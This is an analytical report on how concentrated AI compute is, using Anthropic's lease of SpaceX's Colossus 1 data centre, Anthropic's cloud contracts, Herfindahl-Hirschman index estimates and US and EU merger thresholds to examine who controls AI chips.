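SpaceX owns two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, which its AI division built to train the Grok models. At the end of 2025 they held around 550,000 H100e, about 300,000 of them in Colossus 1, the older centre. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use Colossus 1. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts.

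The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX filed to sell shares. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the filing on his blog. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and part of a newer site nearby, starting at a lower rate in May and June. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also said it was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer site. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, more than twice its reported cloud bill for 2025.

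The figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is a three-year total, but much less was certain because the deal could be ended on notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described it as a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, quote him as adding, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The short term let SpaceX earn money from chips that it could take back fairly soon for its own models.

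The companies later enlarged the deal and pushed back the earliest exit. Under the terms SpaceX published in June, either side could have left by early November 2026. The terms Anthropic published in October cover two agreements, which together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Forlini puts the maximum value through 2029 at $120.5 billion. If both agreements had run at full price from the start of October, and either company gave notice on each as soon as it could, the payments would total less than $25 billion.

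Until then, Anthropic decides what runs on Colossus 1, and SpaceX can't lawfully lend it to anyone else. SpaceX still owns the building and the chips, and can see how heavily Anthropic, a direct competitor, is using them. Either company can end the lease. Anthropic would save money but lose the compute by leaving, whereas SpaceX could deprive a competitor of compute and make it available to its own developers.

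### What Anthropic's other contracts fix

Anthropic's larger suppliers have given it longer terms. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains why the share filing was useful here: earlier announcements had left it unclear whether AI companies' spending commitments were minimums they had to pay or limits on what they could buy. For Anthropic's three main clouds they are minimums. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, takes the terms from the first amendment to the filing, dated 2 November 2026. The SpaceX lease is included for comparison:

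| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |
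| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice after an initial period |

Spread evenly over their terms, the three cloud minimums come to about $34 billion a year. SpaceX's price at full delivery is about $37 billion a year, so Anthropic's least secure supplier, SpaceX, could also be its most expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments between July and September. That was about half of its compute spending for the quarter, but it probably paid for well under half of the chips Anthropic used, since Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute on long contracts.

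A minimum payment secures the supplier's revenue more firmly than the tenant's compute. Forlini reports that Anthropic also warns investors that its three cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", since they compete with it in AI. Some of the promised capacity doesn't exist yet. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) find in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in total commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier raising money, finding a site or getting regulatory approval. One supplier, the cloud company Lambda, loses $34.9 billion of business if it fails to secure a lease on its building. Counting signed contracts would therefore overstate the compute that Anthropic can be sure of having.

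Anthropic filed a second amendment, *S-1/A-2*, on 10 November. The amendment raised the company's total compute commitments to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases. If the programme works, Anthropic will have whole sites to itself and its landlords will have less reason to want the chips back, but the partners' staff will still be the ones who can switch off the power.

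### The electricity precedent

US electricity regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that owns few power plants can still push up prices if it decides when other companies' plants run. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, therefore considers more than which plants a seller owns when it decides whether the seller is too powerful to be allowed to charge market prices.

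Under Order No. 697 (2007), FERC decides who controls a power plant by examining all the circumstances of a contract rather than applying a fixed test. It attributes the plant's capacity to a seller if the seller has enough control to affect whether that capacity reaches the market. Under a tolling agreement, for example, the buyer typically supplies the fuel, decides when the plant runs and takes the power, while the owner maintains the plant for a fee, so the capacity normally counts as the buyer's. A seller must declare who it believes controls a contracted plant and seek written agreement from the other parties. If they disagree, FERC can ask for the contract.

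FERC later made part of this more mechanical. Since Order No. 816 (2015), a seller must include in its total any firm power purchases of a year or more for which it has also reserved firm transmission, whether or not it operates the plant. A company that has sold power on such terms can deduct it, so the same megawatts needn't appear in two companies' totals.

The comparison to a tolling agreement works well for a dedicated campus. Amazon maintains the Indiana site, and Anthropic decides what it computes. The SpaceX lease is harder to classify because it nominally runs until 2029, but either side can end it within months.

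FERC is also concerned with a different harm. A generator abuses its position by withholding electricity, and once the electricity is on the grid, it hardly matters who made it or what the buyer does with it. With AI compute, withholding is only part of the danger. Misuse and power seizure depend on what someone runs on the chips, so an attribution test for compute has to cover the workload as well as access.

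Evidence about AI compute is also scarcer. FERC can require companies to explain their contracts, but an outside analyst of compute has to piece them together. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's filing with those of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and counted 18 relationships. Only four appear by name in both companies' filings. Four more appear only in the other company's filing, including a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai.

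### A rule that adds up to 100%

Suppose a rule gives each actor some fraction of every chip. If cᵢ is the capacity of chip i in H100e, and wᵢₐ is the fraction of it that goes to actor a, then

share of actor a = Σᵢ (wᵢₐ × cᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ cᵢ

The shares sum to 100% as long as the fractions for each chip sum to one. Many rules meet this condition, including one that splits every rented chip equally between owner and tenant. But splitting Colossus 1 this way would credit SpaceX and Anthropic with 150,000 H100e each, even though one of them can use all 300,000 and the other can use none.

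It is better to assign each chip entirely to one actor, after fixing the period in question. A rented chip counts as the owner's if the owner has the right to take it back within that period, and otherwise as the tenant's. If the tenant sublets the chip, the same test applies between the tenant and the subtenant. Idle chips count as their owner's, and chips running a hosted model count as the cloud company's. A division's chips count as its parent company's. If the partners in a joint venture can only make decisions together, the venture counts as a separate actor.

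Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 can show what this does, although the lease began five months later. They put SpaceX's use at 615,000 H100e and Anthropic's at 1.19 million, out of about 16 million running worldwide. Leaving aside the adjustment for hosted models, the lease as it stands in December 2026 would change them as follows (in thousands of H100e):

| Method | SpaceX | Anthropic | Everyone else | Total |
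|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lease | 615 | 1,190 | 14,195 | 16,000 |
| Rule, over the next three months | 315 | 1,490 | 14,195 | 16,000 |
| Rule, over the next year | 615 | 1,190 | 14,195 | 16,000 |
| Colossus 1 counted for both companies | 615 | 1,490 | 14,195 | 16,300 |

Anthropic controls Colossus 1 over a three-month horizon because SpaceX can't take it back before April, but SpaceX controls it over a year because it can take it back without Anthropic's consent. Counting it for both companies makes the shares add up to 101.9%. That error is small, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so counting all of their rented compute twice would add nearly 20 percentage points to the total.

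The power to cut off access has to be measured separately, by assigning each chip to whoever operates the site. By this count, SpaceX has the 550,000 H100e at its two Memphis sites, with or without the lease, and Anthropic has almost nothing. Over three months, Anthropic could use about 9% of the world's running compute, but the companies operating the sites could switch off nearly all of it, which makes them a possible check on what Anthropic does.

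## How concentrated is AI compute today?

Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five leading AI developers used about 38% of the compute then running. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for the same date ranges from 325 to 2,220, depending on which companies we count and which total we use to calculate their shares. Some markets further up the supply chain have an HHI above 8,000.

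### Owners

Epoch AI credits Google with about 5 million of the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, which is still the latest date for its published owner shares. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives figures from the same dataset for the other hyperscalers, and Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave and xAI separately. Squaring each share gives its contribution to the HHI:

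| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share | HHI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 | 17.3% | 298 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.3% | 28 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.3 | 21.5% | not squared |
| Total | 20.0 | 100% | 1,265 |

Network World puts Microsoft at "just under" 3.5 million and Oracle at "just over" 1 million, so those two rows are approximate.

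The five hyperscalers' holdings add up to 71% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's published figure and is up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter about the same data put their share at about two thirds, up from about 60%. Epoch AI once counted some Oracle chips twice, which probably explains the difference, because adding a million H100e to the total lowers the hyperscalers' share to 68%.

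The HHI of 1,265 is a lower bound because it includes no points for the owners in the last group. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. If so, nobody in the last group has more than 0.85 million H100e, and the most concentrated possibility is five more owners of about CoreWeave's size, which would add 90 points. The HHI would then be between 1,265 and 1,355, equivalent to between seven and eight equal owners.

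The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 specialised AI clouds in the US and Europe combined. Even counting all Chinese companies as a single owner adds only 30 points, or 77 if the central estimate for smuggled chips is included.

Errors in Google's share matter more, because Google contributes half of the index's points. Almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e are TPUs, and without them it would own about as much as Oracle. Epoch AI's interval for the TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, which puts the index between about 1,170 and 1,340. The index would also be about 1,170 if TPUs did a fifth less useful work than their rated speed suggests.

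### Users

The picture changes when we look at who uses the compute. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e (millions) | 90% interval | Share of all running compute | Share of the five's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 10.9% | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 7.4% | 19.4% |
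| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 6.2% | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| All five | 6.127 | | 38.3% | 100% |
| HHI | | | 325 | 2,220 |

Both index values use the same five estimates. Dividing by the five developers' combined 6.1 million H100e instead of the 16 million running worldwide makes each share 2.6 times as large and each squared share 6.8 times as large.

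Neither value is a good measure of concentration among all users. The 325 figure leaves out the squared shares of whoever used the other 62%, and some of those users may be large. Epoch AI doesn't know, for example, how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models. If no unlisted user had a larger share than OpenAI, the index could be as high as 970. The 2,220 figure is calculated as if the five developers were the whole market.

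Counting parent companies instead of their AI labs raises the lower bound on the HHI. Google kept at least half of its running fleet for itself, or about 2 million H100e (12.5% of the world total). Meta doesn't rent out its chips, so its 11.5% owner share is a reasonable estimate of what it controlled. Replacing the two labs' shares with these gives an HHI of at least 480, which is closer to a measure of control.

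Leases can change these figures quickly. Adding Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 to the end-2025 estimates raises the HHI by about 20 points if shares are measured against all running compute, and by about 140 points if they are measured against the five developers' combined compute.

The HHI can also stay almost the same while the gap at the top changes a lot. If DeepMind had only 1.008 million H100e, the low end of its interval, the HHI of the five developers would still be about 2,220, because DeepMind's smaller share would lower the index almost exactly as much as the others' larger shares would raise it. But OpenAI's lead over the next largest developer would be 553,000 H100e instead of 160,000.

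### Cloud revenue and model usage

Economists often have revenue figures but no data on capacity. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure from Synergy Research Group data on 2025 revenue. The three largest providers had 63% of the market and would contribute 1,323 points by themselves if they were equal in size.

The result is close to the 1,265 for owners of AI chips, but this is largely a coincidence, because cloud revenue includes storage and ordinary computing that needs no AI chips, and excludes the chips Google uses for its own products and all of Meta's chips. Akimitsu labels cloud revenue a proxy for installed capacity.

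Akimitsu's index for the use of frontier models is lower, at about 1,150. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. The largest provider on OpenRouter had 19% of usage in July 2026. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity that month, many times the Chinese share of AI compute. The data also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so this index is a poor guide to who uses the world's chips.

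### Countries

AI compute is much more concentrated by country than by company. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those two shares give an HHI of at least 5,280. If no other country has more than China, the remaining 18% can add at most about 160 points.

The 10% is about twice the share of AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, but close to the 9% share that includes smuggled chips.

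Counting models instead of compute puts China slightly ahead of the United States. In Akimitsu's sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025, Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68. The HHI from those two shares is about 4,040, which is also high. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. A count of releases gives a small model the same weight as one that took a hundred times the compute to develop.

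### Up the supply chain

The markets that supply the chips are more concentrated than the ownership of the finished product. Akimitsu uses the HHI for each of these steps:

| Step | Leading suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three firms with 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the largest has about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 |
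| Gallium production | China with 99% | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips | ASML with 100% | About 10,000 |

US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800, and all five steps do. Unlisted suppliers barely change a score when one firm is so large. For example, the packaging score of 8,100 is the square of the largest firm's 90% share, and if a single competitor did all the remaining packaging, it would add only 100 points.

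For AI chip design, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%, which would put the HHI at 7,400 or more. The HHI for existing compute appears lower, based on Epoch AI's figures. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Huawei's chips make up about 5.5 million of the 20 million H100e, which leaves at most 72% for Nvidia and an HHI of no more than about 5,650. Google and Amazon design their chips largely for their own data centres, so a market share based on chips offered for sale can leave them out.

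Suppliers such as TSMC and ASML have power over new chips, but they can't take back the ones already in a customer's data centre. A customer that gets no new chips still loses share quickly, because the world's stock is growing so fast.

A supplier of a cheap but essential material can have the same power without being able to raise the price of a chip very much. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result from the economics of production:

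percentage rise in a product's cost ≈ percentage rise in the input's price × the input's share of the cost

If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip. China introduced export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

### Counting relationships instead of chips

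In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) build a network of the dependencies between companies, which an HHI for each layer doesn't measure. They start with 36 developers of large AI models and run Google searches about them for each month since November 2022. They then use a language model to extract relationships between companies from the resulting news articles, press releases and company blogs. Supply relationships are shown as arrows from supplier to customer, and investments, partnerships and ownership are labeled separately.

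By October 2026, the researchers had collected more than 13,000 documents and identified about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 excluding those that appear only rarely. They find close and sometimes circular relationships, which a table of market shares would not show. In circular financing, for example, one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first.

Cen and colleagues also analyse how concentrated the network is, but this counts relationships rather than computing capacity. Anthropic's commitment to Google is more than ten times as large as its commitment to Akamai, but each counts as one supply relationship. An organisation with many small partners can therefore be central to the network. Coverage is also densest around the 36 developers from which the search began, and private deals don't appear at all. The network is more useful for finding shared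 suppliers than for estimating anyone's share of compute.

### Is ownership becoming more concentrated?

The share of AI compute owned by hyperscalers rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. It is uncertain whether that share has kept rising, because the total stock has grown so much since then. If quarterly additions continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, buyers added about 19 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, and the end-2025 shares would cover only about half of the chips sold by September.

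Nvidia's sales provide some evidence about the newer half. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in its third fiscal quarter. That is 56% of the revenue but probably about 58% of the chips, because hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than smaller clouds. Hyperscalers owned about 60% of all Nvidia compute at the end of 2025, so purchases at this rate would reduce their share only slightly.

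Growth in Google's own chips, by contrast, tends to raise the hyperscalers' share. TPU shipments of 2 million H100e would be about a quarter of all the AI compute sold in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a fifth of the stock at the end of 2025. Google won't own all of the new TPUs, since Broadcom planned to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic. Together, these figures suggest that the hyperscalers' combined share hasn't changed much in 2026.

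### Are OpenAI and Anthropic gaining share?

The evidence for growing concentration among users is stronger, particularly for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

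A developer's rent covers all the chips it uses, old and new, so growth in rent should be compared with growth in the world's stock of compute, which tripled in 2025. If the price per unit of compute stayed constant, Anthropic's share would be growing and OpenAI's would be holding steady. But prices have moved in both directions, with chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year and rental prices rising by about 30% in early 2026.

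It is also uncertain how much OpenAI's share of all AI compute sold grew between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The share rose from about 6% to 9% if estimated from the company's electrical power, but only from 7.6% to 8.2% if estimated from its cloud spending.

Epoch AI illustrates where faster growth could lead. Suppose two developers together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples:

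share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

| Years from now | Combined share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The two developers pass 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year. If they are equal in size, their contribution to the HHI rises from 200 points to about 3,550. The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of running compute at the end of 2025.

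The growth rates are much harder to defend over five years. Compute used by everyone else, including Google and Meta, would have to grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 28% in the fifth. Before the end of the sixth year, the formula gives the two developers a combined share of more than 100%, which is impossible.

Small changes in the assumed growth rates also make a large difference. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the two developers' share reaches 52% after five years instead of 84%. If the world total triples each year but the developers' compute grows only 3.2-fold, as OpenAI's spending suggests its own compute did in 2025, their share reaches 28%. If growth in the world total slows to 2.5-fold a year and the developers' compute still quadruples, they would be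 using all of the world's AI compute in less than three and a half years.

### What could stop the two developers' rise

OpenAI's own plans imply slower growth. The company expects its power capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch AI uses, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If chips also improve as they did during OpenAI's recent expansion, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world total in the illustration.

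Chip production is another limit. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic use a small part of all AI compute, they can grow by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds more. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Keeping up fourfold growth from there would require this spending to more than double every year, even as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

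Developers also have to pay for the compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic's later results were weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose to $17 billion but grew more slowly than before, and that the company returned to an operating loss. Compute and infrastructure costs exceeded half of revenue. Investors may cover such losses for some time, but fourfold growth in spending can't continue for long unless revenue grows at a similar rate.

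Nvidia has tightened its financing terms for smaller cloud companies, which are an important alternative to the hyperscalers for developers that rent compute. Tunguz argues that this pushes Nvidia back towards the hyperscalers, which are building chips to replace Nvidia's. If smaller clouds buy fewer chips as a result, ownership of compute will become more concentrated, and OpenAI and Anthropic will depend more on companies that compete with them.

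## How do competition authorities measure concentration, and does their method fit compute?

Competition authorities work out which products a buyer could switch between, calculate each seller's share of that group, and compare the result with published thresholds. Much of this method applies to compute, especially the rules about what to count and who controls it, but the thresholds do not. If we treat SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic as a merger, it is presumed harmful under the American test but considered probably harmless under the test that the European Commission proposed in 2026.

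### What could customers switch to?

In competition law, a market is a group of products that buyers treat as substitutes. The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, describes several ways to define one. In the most formal, the hypothetical monopolist test, an analyst supposes that one company sells every product in the group. If that company could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5%, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow, and the analyst adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test.

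Analysts often use a break-even calculation to decide how many lost customers are too many:

critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + profit margin)

Both the price rise and the margin are percentages of the old price. Suppose an hour on an AI chip rents for $2.00, and the owner would save $0.40 in electricity and other costs by leaving the chip idle. The margin is 80%, so the critical loss for a 5% price rise is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or 5.9%. A monopolist would gain from the rise if it lost less than 5.9% of its rented hours. High margins make the critical loss small, but the department points out that they usually also mean customers are not very sensitive to price, so few would leave.

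If AI chips became more expensive, a frontier developer could not switch to training on ordinary processors. It could switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's, and Anthropic already uses all three, which is a reason to count them as one market. Developers kept increasing their spending when rental prices rose in early 2026. This is consistent with a lack of substitutes, but demand was also growing, so we can't tell how many customers a price rise alone would have driven away.

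The agencies can also define a narrower market around particular customers, if suppliers can charge those customers different prices and the customers can't avoid those prices by buying through someone else. Frontier developers seem to meet both conditions, because they negotiate individual contracts for whole campuses and few intermediaries could resell them capacity on that scale. Renting compute to frontier developers and renting compute to anyone could therefore both be valid markets. Merging companies usually argue for the broader market, in which their shares are smaller.

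In both of those markets, cloud companies sell compute. Frontier models are a different market, where the sellers are developers and compute is part of their productive capacity. An analyst has to say which market a share belongs to, because Oracle, for example, sells a lot of compute but does not develop frontier models.

### Revenue, units or capacity

The agencies choose a measure that reflects how companies in the market compete. The US Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* gives five examples, each of which has a counterpart in AI:

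| Measure | When it is useful | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Data are easy to get, and sales show what attracts customers | Cloud revenue |
| Units sold | A cheap unit can replace an expensive one | H100e sold |
| Revenue from new customers | Buyers sign long contracts or rarely switch | Contracts signed this year |
| Capacity | Products are alike, and strength depends on expanding output quickly | H100e running |
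| Number of users or frequency of use | Price plays little or no part | Requests sent to each model |

Capacity is the natural measure for compute because an H100e of one cloud company's chips can do roughly the same work as an H100e of another's. Revenue would understate Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which cost far less per H100e than Nvidia's. The guidelines recommend using unit sales in cases like this, where a much cheaper product takes business from a more expensive one without earning much revenue.

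The agencies' reason for using capacity fits compute less well. They care about spare capacity because it lets a rival respond to a price rise by selling more. The OECD finds that demand for AI compute often exceeds supply, so few owners have much to spare. How quickly a company can expand depends more on its orders, buildings and power. The agencies can also account for this under the guidelines, which count companies that have committed to entering a market soon and let the agencies adjust past shares for reasonably foreseeable changes.

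### Capacity kept for a company's own use

Meta rents out none of its compute, and Google keeps about half of its own for internal use. The 2023 guidelines include self-supplying companies only to the extent that this accurately reflects their competitive significance. That leaves a lot to judgement, and the article *Captive Opacity* finds that successive guidelines have made the treatment of own-use capacity increasingly ambiguous. The 1984 guidelines were more explicit, giving internal consumption as an example of production that the agencies might include if doing so better reflected how supply would respond.

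An authority asks whether a company would start selling the capacity if prices rose. The 2023 guidelines call capacity in a neighbouring market "swing" capacity if its owner can easily and profitably shift it into the market being measured. A company with such capacity may count as a participant before it sells anything there, though owning equipment is not enough if it is inefficient or unavailable. The answer can change quickly. An analyst at the end of 2025 might have left Colossus 1 out of the rental market, but SpaceX leased it to Anthropic five months later.

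Excluding own-use capacity can change who looks dominant. The second column of shares below leaves out Meta's and SpaceX's chips and half of Google's, using the end-2025 ownership figures:

| Owner | Share of all AI compute | Share without this own-use capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25.0% | 17.1% |
| Microsoft | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Meta | 11.5% | excluded |
| Oracle | 5.3% | 7.2% |
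| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| SpaceX | 2.8% | excluded |
| HHI (lower bound) | 1,265 | 1,220 |

Microsoft replaces Google as the largest owner, but the HHI hardly changes. The second column still includes chips that Microsoft, Amazon and smaller owners keep for themselves, because nobody outside those companies knows how many there are.

For catastrophic risk, there is no reason to discount capacity that a company keeps for its own use. The company can put those chips to a dangerous use at least as easily as chips it rents to others, and it doesn't need a customer's agreement.

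### Where the thresholds stand

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* sets out when the agencies presume that a merger harms competition. One test applies to the whole market and the other to the merged company, and both require the merger to raise the HHI by more than 100 points. Merging companies with shares of a% and b% raises the HHI by 2ab, so a company with 20% that buys one with 5% raises it by 200 points.

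| US guidelines | Presumption of harm |
|---|---|
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 |
| 2023, market test | HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 |
| 2023, company test | Merged company's share above 30% and a rise of more than 100 |

The 1,800 and 100 come from the first HHI thresholds, set in 1982. The agencies say they returned to these numbers because they better reflect the law and the risks. The 30% comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case about a bank merger, *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) notes that the HHI rose by roughly 600 points in that case, so the precedent for pairing 30% with a rise of only 100 is weak. It also shows that the newer market test is stricter. Among companies of equal size, a merger that reduces seven to six now triggers the presumption, whereas under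 the 2010 guidelines it had to reduce five to four.

The merging companies can rebut the presumption, and they need stronger evidence the further the numbers exceed the thresholds. The guidelines don't bind judges, but *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) quotes a court that saw "no reason to reject" the 2023 version in favour of an earlier one.

The 2023 thresholds also stayed in place after a change of government. In February 2025, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the guidelines remained in effect, arguing that constant changes would damage the agencies' credibility. The Global Legal Post describes this as a joint decision with the Department of Justice. In August 2026, Akimitsu still treated 1,800 as the agencies' threshold.

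The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, replacing those of 2004 and 2008, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The new guidelines apply to mergers that companies notify after 1 January 2027. The Commission wants to make room for mergers that help European companies grow, and Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) presents the change as a relaxation of the rules.

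The Commission's draft, on which it consulted until June 2026, used thresholds to identify mergers that are unlikely to cause harm. Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* lists four such cases:

- The merging companies have a combined share below 25%.
- Their combined share is below 50% and the HHI rises by less than 150.
- The HHI after the merger is below 1,000.
- The HHI after the merger is between 1,000 and 2,000 and rises by less than 250.

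The final guidelines may use different numbers, and even the draft's numbers were only indications. White & Case's *The European Commission's new draft Merger Guidelines* reports that the Commission stressed how little static shares reveal in fast-changing markets. AI compute is a clear example, since its total tripled in 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, the draft also named ranges of market share and called the one from 25% to just under 40% "material". OpenAI's 28% of the five leading developers' compute would fall in that range.

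### Colossus 1 as a merger

Suppose the five leading developers are the only sellers of frontier models, and we measure their shares by the compute they use. The lease moves 300,000 H100e from SpaceX to Anthropic:

| Developer | Before the lease | After the lease |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 16.3% |
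| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| HHI | 2,220 | 2,360 |

If a tenant with share a leases t percentage points from an owner with share b, then

change in HHI = 2t × (a − b + t)

Here the increase is 2 × 4.9 × (19.4 − 10.0 + 4.9), or about 140 points. A full merger of the two developers would have added about 390. A lease of around 230,000 H100e would have been enough to add 100.

The result depends on whose thresholds we use:

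| Test | Result for the lease |
|---|---|
| US 2023, market test | Presumed harmful: HHI of 2,360, up 140 |
| US 2023, company test | Not met: Anthropic has 24.3% |
| US 2010 | Not met: HHI below 2,500, and a rise below 200 |
| EU draft, share below 25% | Probably harmless |
| EU draft, share below 50% and rise below 150 | Probably harmless |

The American presumption is weaker than it looks here, because five companies always have an HHI of at least 2,000. That is above the 1,800 threshold, so any deal that added 100 points would trigger the presumption. Microsoft and Amazon are also not among the five. If they were included, and each used as much compute for its own frontier models as SpaceXAI did before the lease, the lease would raise the HHI by 97, from about 1,680 to 1,780, and fall just short of both thresholds.

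The five developers may be too narrow a group to count as a market. If a hypothetical monopolist owned only these five and raised their prices by 5%, some customers would switch to Chinese models, which already lead on OpenRouter. Large businesses with long contracts might stay, because they can't switch as easily as OpenRouter's customers, but the monopolist could well lose too much business for the price rise to be profitable.

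A merger also normally removes a competitor permanently. SpaceX still develops its own models and can take the chips back within a year, and the HHI doesn't rise over that period.

More important for catastrophic risk, the index depends on where Anthropic got its chips as well as how many it has. If Anthropic had instead bought 300,000 H100e of new chips, it would have had the same amount of compute, but SpaceX would have lost none and the five developers' HHI would have fallen by about 8 points. In either case, OpenAI has 160,000 H100e more than DeepMind, the next largest developer.

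### Minority stakes

The ordinary HHI treats two companies as fully independent even if one owns part of the other. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI in 2000 that adjusts for this. If company A owns a fraction f of its competitor B, A has less reason to take business from B, because it loses part of what B loses. How much to add depends on whether A also controls B's decisions:

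- A has no control over B: add f × a × b
- A has full control over B: add (f + 1/f) × a × b

where a and b are the two companies' percentage shares. When f is 1, the second formula gives 2ab, the same as a merger.

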